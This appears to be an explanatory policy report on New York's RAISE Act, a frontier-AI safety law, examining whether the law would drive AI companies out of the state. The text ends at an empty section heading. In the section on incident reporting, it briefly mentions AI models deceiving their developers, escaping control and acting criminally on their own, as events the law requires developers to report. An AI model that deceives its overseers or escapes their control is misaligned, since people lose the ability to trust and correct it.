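# The claim that New York's RAISE Act would drive AI companies out of the state

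## What the RAISE Act requires and which companies it reaches

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Companies that train these models must report serious incidents to the state, and large companies must also publish safety plans and register. Between May and December 2025, trade groups, investors and business writers warned that the law would drive AI companies out of New York. They said developers would move away, stop offering their models in the state, or lose investors to other places.

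Most of those warnings concerned a harsher text than the one that applies from 2027, so the two versions need to be kept apart.

### The bill of June 2025 and the law of 2027

State senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on March 27, 2025, and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. An early version, S6953-A, on the New York State Senate's website, also required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. Both provisions were gone when the legislature passed the bill. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the date of passage as June 12.

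Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). By then she and the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. Her signing memorandum, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected that the bill set broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026. It repeals the first text and replaces it with one modeled largely on SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for developers of the largest models. It also moves the effective date from ninety days after signature to January 1, 2027.

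The table's middle column follows the bill the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The right column follows the amending bill, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026).

| | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (in effect January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models | Developers that have trained a frontier model and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
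| Models distilled from larger ones | Count as frontier models if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Ban on releasing a model with "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Yes | No |
| Safety documents | A safety and security protocol, public with redactions; test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | A public safety framework; a public report with each new frontier model |
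| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fines | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Filing and fee | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
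| Universities | Exempt for academic research | Exempt for academic research if in New York State |

The loss of the release ban probably matters more to the warnings that companies would leave than the smaller fines do. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued in court that a model was too dangerous to offer in New York, and a developer would have had to guess beforehand what a judge would call an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, through certain weapons or through criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. Such a rule gives a company a reason to keep a doubtful model out of one state. The amended Act has no rule about which models a company may release. It requires a large developer to publish a document describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and then to follow it.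 The law firm MoFo, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, calls the core transparency requirements "largely intact". That is fair, but the release ban was not a transparency requirement.

The amended Act also narrows the duty to report incidents, but keeps the 72-hour deadline. The June bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended Act, the developer must report a theft only if it has led to death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a catastrophic risk that has materialized, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases the danger.

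Some of the changes were unfavorable to developers. The filing and the fee are new, and the office in the Department of Financial Services may add further reporting requirements by regulation. DWT notes that California's agency has no such broad power. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than the 15 days that SB 53 allows.

### Which companies have duties

Both versions of the Act start by defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The amended Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total, as well as the first training run.

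The June bill added a cost test. The computing for a frontier model had to cost over $100 million, but a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs, qualified at $5 million. Plenty of start-ups can spend $5 million, but that alone would not have brought them under the law, because the bill put duties only on a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's frontier model would have trained a "frontier model" but been $94 million short of being a large developer. It could still have come under the law by buying the full rights to a frontier model, because the buyer took on the seller's duties.

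The amended Act has two tiers. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, giving such things as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical incidents. Large frontier developers, those above $500 million in revenue, have the heavier load:

- a safety framework, which they review every year;
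- summaries of their risk assessments in the report on each new model;
- a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models in-house;
- the disclosure statement and the fee.

The fines in section 1427 apply only to large frontier developers. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that managed to train a model of this size would have duties, but that section sets no fine for neglecting them.

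Nearly every other AI business in New York has no duties under the Act. According to DWT, it does not cover companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on top of them. A bank with a chatbot is not covered, nor is a start-up that sells legal software running on Claude. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS contrasts the Act with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would also have put obligations on providers of computing power and on auditors.

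The companies that remain are few and well known. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is below the Act's computing threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, as New York's does. A single model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer, and Anthropic may have one, since Kaplan said only "most." But the reports on new models and on incidents concern frontier models only, so many of the models that New Yorkers use may fall outside those duties even if no company leaves the state.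 A developer that had kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the Act, even if its headquarters were in New York.

### What the scope clause catches

Under section 1425, the Act covers a frontier model only if it is "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. The June bill, which the critics were attacking, had the same wording in its section 1424.

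The clause depends on where the model is, not on the company's address. Any one of the three activities is enough, even if only part of it takes place in New York. A single research team in Brooklyn working on a model trained mostly in California would seem to satisfy "developed in part".

For most companies the important term is "deploy", which the amended Act defines as making a frontier model available to a third party, for example to use, copy or modify. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or test the model does not count. The June definition also covered a developer's own use of its model, except for purposes such as training and testing. Selling access to a customer is deployment under both definitions.

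The Act would still cover a developer with $2 billion in revenue, a frontier model and 300 employees in Manhattan if it moved all of those employees to New Jersey and kept selling subscriptions to Manhattan banks. The company would no longer develop anything in New York, but it would still make its model available to third parties there, so the model would be "deployed in part" in the state. It would still have to publish the same framework, report incidents within 72 hours and pay its share of the office's costs, and it would face the same maximum fines. The only change in its obligations would be that it had no New York office addresses to list in its disclosure statement.

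To take its models out of the law's reach, the company would have to stop developing, deploying and operating them in the state. The Act does not define "operating", so it is unclear what stopping operation would require. A model running on servers in a New York data center appears to be operating in New York, even if all its users live elsewhere, but a regulator or a court would have to decide that.

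Moving offices would let one kind of developer avoid the RAISE Act: a company that builds its model in New York but offers it to nobody there. Such a company probably has little revenue and therefore only the lighter duties. The case could matter more if a bill from late October 2026 becomes law. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

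### Relocation, withdrawal and diversion of investment

The New Jersey example shows why "leaving New York" is too vague to test. It can mean at least three things, and the Act affects each one differently.

Moving offices or staff out of New York does not exempt a developer from the Act if it still has customers in the state. A company might still move in protest or because it expects worse laws to follow, or it might move because of rent or taxes and blame the Act. An office closure is therefore weak evidence of the Act's effect unless something else connects the two.

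A company that withdraws stops offering a model to people and businesses in New York, wherever its own offices are. This can take the model out of the law's reach, but the company loses every customer in the state. A developer that also falls under SB 53 gains little by withdrawing, because that law already requires nearly the same framework and reports. It would mainly avoid the RAISE Act's faster incident reports, the filing and the fee. It would have gained more under the June bill, because withdrawal would also have removed the risk of breaking the release ban.

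Withdrawal is harder for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Publishing the weights fits the definition of deployment because it makes the model available to third parties for copying. A developer can refuse downloads from New York addresses, but it cannot stop someone in another state from passing a copy to a New Yorker. The definitions also leave open whether a copy that someone else runs in New York keeps the model "operating" in the state.

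Diversion of investment happens when founders and investors start or fund AI companies in other states instead. The Act gives them almost no legal reason to do this, because a founder in Austin who trains a frontier model and sells it to New Yorkers will have the same duties as a founder in Brooklyn, and most founders will never train one. They would have to be motivated by a belief that the new office will use its power to add requirements, that the state will pass a follow-up law, or that Albany is generally unfriendly to the industry. Investors do act on such expectations, so diversion is possible. It is much harder to check than the other two effects, because there is no office closure or loss of service to record when a founder never starts a company in New York. Researchers could only detect it by comparing New York's share of AI investment with that of other states, and many things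 besides this law affect that share.

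## Who warned that AI companies would leave, May to December 2025

### The warnings

The earliest warning came on May 12, 2025, when eight trade associations and think tanks and one policy analyst told the leaders of the legislature that companies "may hesitate to deploy advanced AI tools here". Their letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), also predicted that legal uncertainty would "significantly deter investment in AI development", but did not claim that the money would go to another state. Several signatories, such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, are trade groups for technology companies.

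Two and a half weeks later, thirty investors and one investment firm signed a letter warning that strict and uncertain rules would affect where AI companies chose to build, "pushing them towards other states and countries" (Empire Report, *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, 2025). A third of the people who signed came from a single venture capital firm, USV. The signatories had stakes in New York start-ups and help decide on investments, so they could have said what the bill would do to their own, but none of them wrote that they would invest elsewhere.

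The bluntest wording came from American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz. In *Stop the RAISE Act*, a petition page for lawmakers, the coalition said the bill and two others threatened to "drive startups out of the state". On a later page, *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, it asked readers to press Governor Hochul for a veto and listed this among the bill's effects: "Drive businesses out of New York in search of more favorable regulatory environments". Both phrases refer to relocation. The later page also included a warning about diversion, that the bill could drive "talent and capital elsewhere".

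On June 10, two days before the legislature passed the bill, the AI Alliance warned of all three kinds of departure. The AI Alliance is a group of technology companies and universities that promotes open-weight models. Its members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, which hosts such models. In a letter to the legislature's leaders, AI Alliance (2025) wrote that the bill "may lead to a flight of AI developers" out of New York (relocation) and predicted that providers of free models would "prohibit New York companies from using their models" (withdrawal). In its own summary of the letter, the group also warned of "AI talent and investment" going elsewhere (diversion).

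The warnings grew sharper after the bill passed. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. On June 17 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had also signed the May letter, asked Hochul for a veto. CCIA (2025) argued that the bill's liability rules would "force many projects to shut down or move out of state". *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) reported a common criticism that developers "simply wouldn't offer their most advanced AI models" in New York. Zeff thought that this had largely happened in Europe.

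Three op-eds carried the claim to local readers while the bill waited for Hochul's decision:

- John Ravitz, head of the Business Council of Westchester, which has over 1,000 members, wrote that legal uncertainty "could drive developers out of state". This was in River Journal's *As Westchester Embraces AI, The RAISE Act Threatens to Hold Us Back*, and it means relocation.
- Alessi, in *New York needs balance in AI*, warned of "chasing away promising AI projects" and pushing future innovation to other states, which is closer to diversion. Alessi runs the state's association of business incubators.
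- Cameron Miller, who teaches management at Syracuse University, saw a risk of "driving developers and investors to less restrictive states", which covers both. Miller's main worry, in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, was that companies would stop working with New York's universities.

Some prominent critics did not predict departures. On June 18, Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, said the bill would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". It expected New York's finance, advertising and medical sectors to fall behind in using AI, but did not say that any developer would leave. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found some of the bill's key definitions too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". Anthropic was one of the companies the bill was written to cover,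 but the objections that Transformer and Zeff reported did not include a threat to leave. In *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, published on CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project website, the law professor Martin Ebers wrote that the bill would discourage innovation and open-weight development "in New York and beyond", in which case leaving the state would not avoid the harm.

### Reasons that applied to an older text

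Several of the reasons applied more to the bill that Gounardes introduced in March than to the one the legislature passed in June. The March text on the New York State Senate's website required yearly outside audits, set fines as a percentage of a developer's computing costs, and voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability or shifted it to customers. None of these provisions were in the bill as passed.

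The trade associations and the investors wrote in May, when the bill still required audits, so they had good reason to attack them. The sponsors then dropped the audits. Bores told reporters that the large AI companies had refused to accept them, according to *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* (Bellan, 2025). But CCIA was still objecting to the contract clause, which was central to its prediction that projects would move, five days after the legislature had passed a bill without it. Ebers also criticized the passed bill for requiring audits and overriding contracts, though it did neither. Miller wrote of models being delayed "as they await government approval", but neither the March text nor the June bill required such approval.

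The May letter had complained that tying fines to computing costs penalized research. The June bill set fixed maximums instead, which lowered the maximum fines for developers that had spent more than $200 million on their frontier models but raised them for the smallest developers covered. Under the March text, a developer that had spent $100 million faced at most $5 million for a first violation (5%) and $15 million for a later one (15%). Under the June bill, the same developer faced up to $10 million and $30 million.

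### Compliance costs and start-ups

Most of the critics said start-ups would bear the cost. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, replied that the bill's $100 million threshold left small start-ups "completely exempt".

The American Innovators Network countered that the $100 million would be counted "over the entire life of a company" and include all the research behind a model, so "every startup will eventually be covered". It was right that the bill put no time limit on the total, but the rest of its claim doesn't match the passed text. That version's definition of "compute cost" included only the final training run, at market prices, and only the cost of frontier models counted toward the total. The March definition had said "training a model" without mentioning a final run, which may explain the claim about research.

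The running total also mattered less than it sounds, because an ordinary frontier model counted only if it cost over $100 million by itself. The first such model would have put its developer over the line, and a company that trained only smaller models would have stayed at zero however long it operated. Distilled models were the exception, counting from $5 million. A start-up that spent $6 million on each of them would have become a large developer with its seventeenth. A rich start-up could have done that, but the rule would not have covered "every startup".

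The network also argued that more companies would reach $100 million as training became more efficient. This seems backwards, because a developer that spends less to train the same model is further from a limit set in dollars. More companies would have reached the limit only if their spending had grown faster than prices fell.

The AI Alliance made nearly the opposite complaint, that the number of computing operations was a poor measure of risk because small, efficient models already competed with the largest ones. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the same limit of 10^26 operations, which suggests the complaint had some merit. But if the law doesn't cover efficient models, fewer companies have a reason to leave.

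Alessi wrote that the bill would put "significant new compliance burdens" on small and medium-sized businesses that deploy AI. The bill put no burdens on them, because they were not large developers. It could therefore have caused the damage to banks and hospitals that Tech:NYC feared only if developers first withheld or delayed their models. Tech:NYC did not predict withdrawal, but part of its argument seems to depend on it.

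### Misuse by other people

A second complaint was that developers would be held responsible for whatever other people did with their models. The May letter compared this to "holding a car manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road".

The passed bill was much narrower. A harm that another person inflicted counted as the developer's only if three things were true:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it.
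2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. A different design, security measure or safety protocol could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

The harm also had to be large enough to count as "critical harm". Only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and the developer could argue in court that someone else was to blame. CCIA's warning of "lawsuits for things they did not cause or intend" is hard to reconcile with these limits, although the bill did not change existing grounds for lawsuits.

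The critics had a stronger argument about uncertainty. The AI Alliance called foreseeability an "untested" concept. Courts have long used it in negligence cases, and Encode made the same point about "unreasonable risk", but no court had applied either idea to a frontier model. Even Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society, interviewed in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, expected much to depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable". A cautious company might have delayed releasing a model in New York for that reason, but moving its staff out of the state would not have helped.

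### Open-weight models

The best argument that the bill would cause any kind of departure concerned open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for abuse, block a user or switch the model off, and users can strip out the safeguards. The AI Alliance concluded that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-weight models in New York. Developers would then bar New York companies from using them, and those companies would have to pay for models instead of getting them free, or use older ones.

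Encode answered that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open-weight release. It said the security rules applied only to models "within the large developer's control" and that the bill had no provisions on "derivative models", meaning versions that other people have altered. Encode was right about the security rules. Its second point is weaker because, although the bill did not use the term, it required developers to test whether a model could be misused, "modified" or used to create another frontier model in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. The release ban also applied to open-weight models. A developer releasing one would have had to judge that risk for every later version and could not have recalled the model after a mistake.

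"De facto ban" is still an overstatement, because a model too weak to help with a biological weapon would have passed the test whether its weights were open or closed. But the rule would have given developers of the most capable open-weight models a real reason to keep them out of New York. Losing access to those models is also the only way the bill could have hurt start-ups it did not cover, since many of them build on free models. Encode's reply that start-ups were exempt does not address that risk.

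### What evidence the critics offered

No company said in these letters, statements and op-eds that it was likely to leave. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond when Zeff asked for comment. Meta belongs to the AI Alliance, but the Alliance signed its letter as an association, without listing its members. No critic estimated how many companies would leave, or by when. Most wrote that the bill "could" or "may" drive companies out, which makes the warnings hard to prove wrong.

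The figures the critics gave describe the size of New York's technology industry. The investors counted more than 2,000 AI start-ups in the city and $27 billion of investment in its AI companies since 2019. Ravitz counted 450 AI companies among New York's start-ups. These figures show what the state could lose if all the companies left, but they are not evidence that any would leave.

The American Innovators Network gave the largest figure, claiming without a source that "Hundreds of thousands of New York jobs are at risk". The number may be the state's whole high-tech workforce, which Alessi put at 400,000 without suggesting that the bill threatened all those jobs. In its own advertisements on X, the network wrote of "thousands" of jobs. According to the investors' letter, New York City had 40,000 "AI-ready workers", so the loss would have been far below hundreds of thousands even if all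 of them had left.

### Lobbying and advertising

The American Innovators Network planned to spend "north of six figures" against the RAISE Act and other AI bills, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. In October 2025, Transformer found in state disclosure records that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year. In one of them, the firm J Strategies agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included online petitions and recruiting local supporters.

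Transformer also found from advertising records that the network had spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against the RAISE Act. These advertisements had appeared more than six million times since late June. The network had also spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 on Facebook advertisements, which appeared about two million times between June and early August. Some of these gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Y Combinator, a California firm that funds start-ups, joined Andreessen Horowitz in backing the push for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025).

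The AI Alliance spent less, between $17,000 and $25,000, on advertisements with a possible audience of over two million people, according to Meta's advertising library, cited by Field (2025) in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. The advertisements started on November 23 under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". They warned of a slowdown in an industry "powering 400,000 high-tech jobs", but the wording Field quoted did not predict that companies would leave. The Alliance's members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked these and other member universities whether they knew about the campaign, and none commented before publication.

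When Hochul signed the bill in December, the American Innovators Network changed its tone. In the group's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, executive director Vanessa Day thanked Hochul for the amendments and complained of a "growing patchwork" of state laws.

### Leading the Future and the race for Congress

The most expensive campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, made little use of the claim that AI companies would leave. Leading the Future, which ran it, is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit on elections. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target. Its leaders told Bellan in a statement that the RAISE Act was part of a "patchwork" of state laws that would help China overtake the United States, and that the act would hold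 back AI jobs in New York and nationwide. The group wants a single federal rule, and arguing that companies would move to other states does little to support that.

Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the super PAC's first advertisement, in December, attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level. The second, in January 2026, cost $326,000, nearly three times as much as the first, and instead focused on Bores's former job at the data company Palantir and that company's work for the immigration agency ICE. Bores denied having worked on the ICE contract, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

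Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Leading the Future had spent $8 million against Bores, while groups that favor AI regulation, including one that Anthropic backed, had spent $19 million supporting him. The result is weak evidence of whether voters believed that AI companies would leave, because Lasher was already the favorite, had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

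## How the sponsors replied, and what earlier laws show

The bill's supporters answered that New York was too good a market for AI companies to give up. Just after the vote in June 2025, Alex Bores told TechCrunch there was "no economic reason" for companies to withhold their models from the state. He did allow for some "political pettiness" (Shapiro 2025, *New York Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Targeting Frontier Models*).

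Encode said companies keep working in New York because of the size of its market and the access to talent. Market size gives companies a reason to keep offering their models in the state, and talent gives them a reason to keep their offices there. Neither has much effect on whether investment goes to other states instead, because a founder in Austin can sell to New Yorkers without hiring any of them.

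Encode also argued that the bill largely matched what companies had already promised. Bores said the same on CNBC, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. They were partly right. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below a set limit. But the companies set those limits themselves. Under the June bill, a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable.

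Bores blurred this difference in a November op-ed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, which described the ban as covering models that the developers' "own tests find" too dangerous. The bill's ban did not depend on the developer's tests. The op-ed also accused the companies of having "failed to meet voluntary commitments" in order to release models faster. If so, the bill would have burdened them by forcing any company that had been cutting its testing short to slow down.

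### What New York is worth to a developer

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing allows a rough check of the economic argument. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion. About a third of that came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*, 2026). New York's economy produced $2.47 trillion in 2025 (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Gross Domestic Product*, 2026), about 8% of the national total, which 智通財經 (2025), another Chinese financial outlet, put at over $30 trillion.

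The table is illustrative and assumes that New York's share of Anthropic's US revenue equals its share of the US economy, and that two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue still came from the United States in 2026. The second row uses four times the $17.0 billion in third-quarter revenue that Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Illustration | Worldwide revenue | US revenue (two-thirds) | New York revenue (8%) | Compared with a $30 million fine |
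|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $3.1 billion | $245 million | 8 times |
| A year at the pace of July–September 2026 | $68 billion | $45 billion | $3.6 billion | 120 times |

Based on the 2025 figures, Anthropic's fines would have exceeded its New York revenue only after nine violations in a year, each fined at the June bill's maximum ($10 million for the first and $30 million for each later one). At the later pace, the company would earn $30 million in the state in about three days.

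The cost of complying looks smaller still. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, a critical op-ed for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) asked several AI models to read the bill and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $500 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $1.4 million. This is weak evidence, since the estimates came from language models and varied widely. Rinehart was also describing the earlier text, which required yearly outside audits. But the highest estimate would have to be more than 100 times too low for compliance to cost as much as Anthropic's New York revenue in 2025.

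A developer that left New York would lose less than its full revenue there, because it would no longer pay to serve customers in the state. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs came to 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. Some of that presumably pays for training, so leaving New York would not have saved the whole share. Even if it had, Anthropic would have given up about half its New York revenue, which could otherwise have gone toward its other costs.

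The 8% may also be too low. Less than a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, and New York has many of the banks and law firms that buy AI in bulk. A bank might drop a supplier everywhere if its Manhattan headquarters could not use the product. Withdrawal would also be awkward because about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which would have had to turn New Yorkers away as well.

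The calculation leaves out the court order that the attorney general could have sought under the June bill. An order could have hurt a developer more outside New York than inside it, where the worst it could do was stop sales that a withdrawing developer would lose anyway. If a New York court had found that a model posed an unreasonable risk of mass death, customers and lawyers elsewhere would have heard about it. A developer with a doubtful model might have given up $245 million to avoid that. This was the best economic reason for withholding a model, and it no longer applied once the release ban was dropped.

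### Developers that earn little in the state

Bores's argument is much weaker for a company that gives its model away. Suppose the developer of an open-weight model earns $20 million a year in the United States by hosting it for customers. New York's 8% share would be $1.6 million. Compliance at the highest of Rinehart's estimates would take nearly all of that in the first year, and the maximum fine for a first violation would equal six years of New York revenue. A developer with no income from the model would have even less reason to stay, apart from the goodwill and influence of having many users.

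The amended Act mostly solves this problem for small companies, since its fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It doesn't solve the problem for Meta, whose advertising revenue is far above that threshold even if a particular model earns nothing. Meta could refuse New Yorkers permission to download a model and keep selling them advertising, and it has already done something similar in Europe.

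### The New York laws that supporters cited

Encode wrote that opponents had made "the same 'exodus' argument" about three earlier New York bills and that no exodus had followed. Two of the three bills could not have provided evidence either way by then.

- The SAFE for Kids Act restricts addictive social media feeds for minors. Hochul signed it in June 2024, but it takes effect only 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, and in September 2025 she had published only a draft.
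- The Health Information Privacy Act never became law. The legislature passed it in January 2025 and Hochul vetoed it that December.
- The Digital Fair Repair Act, which requires electronics makers to give owners and repair shops access to manuals, parts and tools, took effect in December 2023.

Of the laws Encode cited, only the repair law was already in force. It is a fair comparison in some ways, because it makes large manufacturers share information without requiring a licence, and Hochul negotiated a softer text before signing it. Apple and Samsung kept selling phones in New York. But Encode cited no count of companies before and after the law, and a phone maker would lose far more by leaving New York than the developer of a free model would.

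Bores chose better examples in the November op-ed. New York's Department of Financial Services introduced cybersecurity rules for financial companies in 2017, and the SHIELD Act of 2019 required any business holding New Yorkers' private data to protect it. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware", Bores wrote. The 2017 rules closely resemble the RAISE Act because they require companies to write a security program, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The SHIELD Act, like the RAISE Act, applies to companies wherever their offices are, so they could not have avoided it by moving to Delaware.

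Some financial firms did leave. AllianceBernstein, an investment manager, announced in 2018 that it would move its headquarters to Nashville, but it cited taxes and living costs. The comparison with AI developers is flawed because no state licence ties them to New York. The 2017 rules applied to banks, insurers and others that already held a New York licence, and a company could escape them only by giving up the licence and with it the right to do that business in the state.

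In another op-ed that November, Bores and Spence, who leads a union of state employees, compared the bill to building codes, which "don't stop construction" (*RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, 2025). The comparison is little help in predicting whether AI companies would leave, because a landlord cannot move a building out of New York.

### The BitLicense

The best New York precedent for the warning comes from the same Department of Financial Services. In June 2015 it issued rules requiring most companies that handled virtual currency for New Yorkers to get a licence, soon known as the BitLicense. Companies already in business had until early August to apply. About ten of them announced that they would stop serving the state, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex.

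Kraken said it left because the cost of the licence exceeded what the New York market was worth to it, which is almost how Bores would put it ten years later. Its chief executive still defended the decision in 2018, when he publicly refused to answer a set of questions from the state's attorney general and called leaving New York wise.

Companies do sometimes leave New York over a law. But most of these companies had their offices elsewhere, Kraken in San Francisco and Bitfinex in Hong Kong, so they withdrew from the New York market rather than relocating. The rule they faced was also much heavier than the RAISE Act. A company needed the department's permission to operate, had to hold capital against losses, and needed written approval before it introduced a new product. Bitstamp, an exchange that did apply, said its application cost about $100,000. That is less than the highest compliance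 estimate for the RAISE Act, but many virtual-currency companies in 2015 were start-ups with very little revenue in New York. Approval was also slow, and the department granted only three licences in the first two years.

The companies with more to gain in the state stayed. Coinbase applied, received a licence in 2017, and remained after agreeing in 2023 to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. Robinhood's virtual-currency business also stayed after paying $30 million in 2022, the same amount as the highest fine in the June bill. This fits Bores's view that companies compare the cost of a law with the value of the market. It also shows why a low-revenue developer might decide differently from Anthropic.

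The RAISE Act does not require such approval. But the same department will administer it, and an investor who remembers 2015 might reasonably worry about how the department will use its power to add reporting requirements.

### AI products in Europe

Critics pointed to AI products that had arrived in Europe late or not at all, while the sponsors pointed to the companies that had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In their statement of August 21, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025), Gounardes and Bores said that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had shown the industry's objections to be "a lie".

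That was too strong. The code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act behind it is binding. Signing the code gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way. Signing therefore suggests that the companies could do the work and wanted to stay in Europe, but not that they would do the same for New York, whose economy is roughly one-eighth the size of Europe's.

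Still, the code supports the sponsors' case in a way they did not explain. Its safety chapter already calls for a safety framework and incident reports, so a company that has prepared these for the EU can reuse much of the work in New York. Fines can also be much higher in Europe, at up to 3% of worldwide revenue. For Anthropic, which signed the code, the maximum would have been about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but it did not leave Europe.

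The delays were real, but the companies mostly blamed other laws:

- Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's privacy law.
- Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, when the same regulator objected to training on users' posts. A limited version arrived in March 2025.
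- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025.
- Meta also withheld the open-weight Llama models that could process images, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was again mainly about training data and the GDPR.

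These laws all work differently from the RAISE Act. The GDPR limits the data a company may train on, and the Digital Markets Act can require changes to the product, so complying can take months of engineering. New York's amended Act mostly requires paperwork. But the June bill's release ban, like the European laws, could have kept a finished model off the market.

Europe does weaken the argument from market size, though. Apple and Google kept products out of an economy eight times as large as New York's for months, so a large market does not guarantee prompt access. Europe's size does seem to have ensured that the products came eventually. The exception was Meta's Llama, which is free. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using its image models, although Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them.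 Llama 4 came with the same restriction in April 2025. These restrictions are very close to what the AI Alliance predicted for New York.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

### California's vetoed bill

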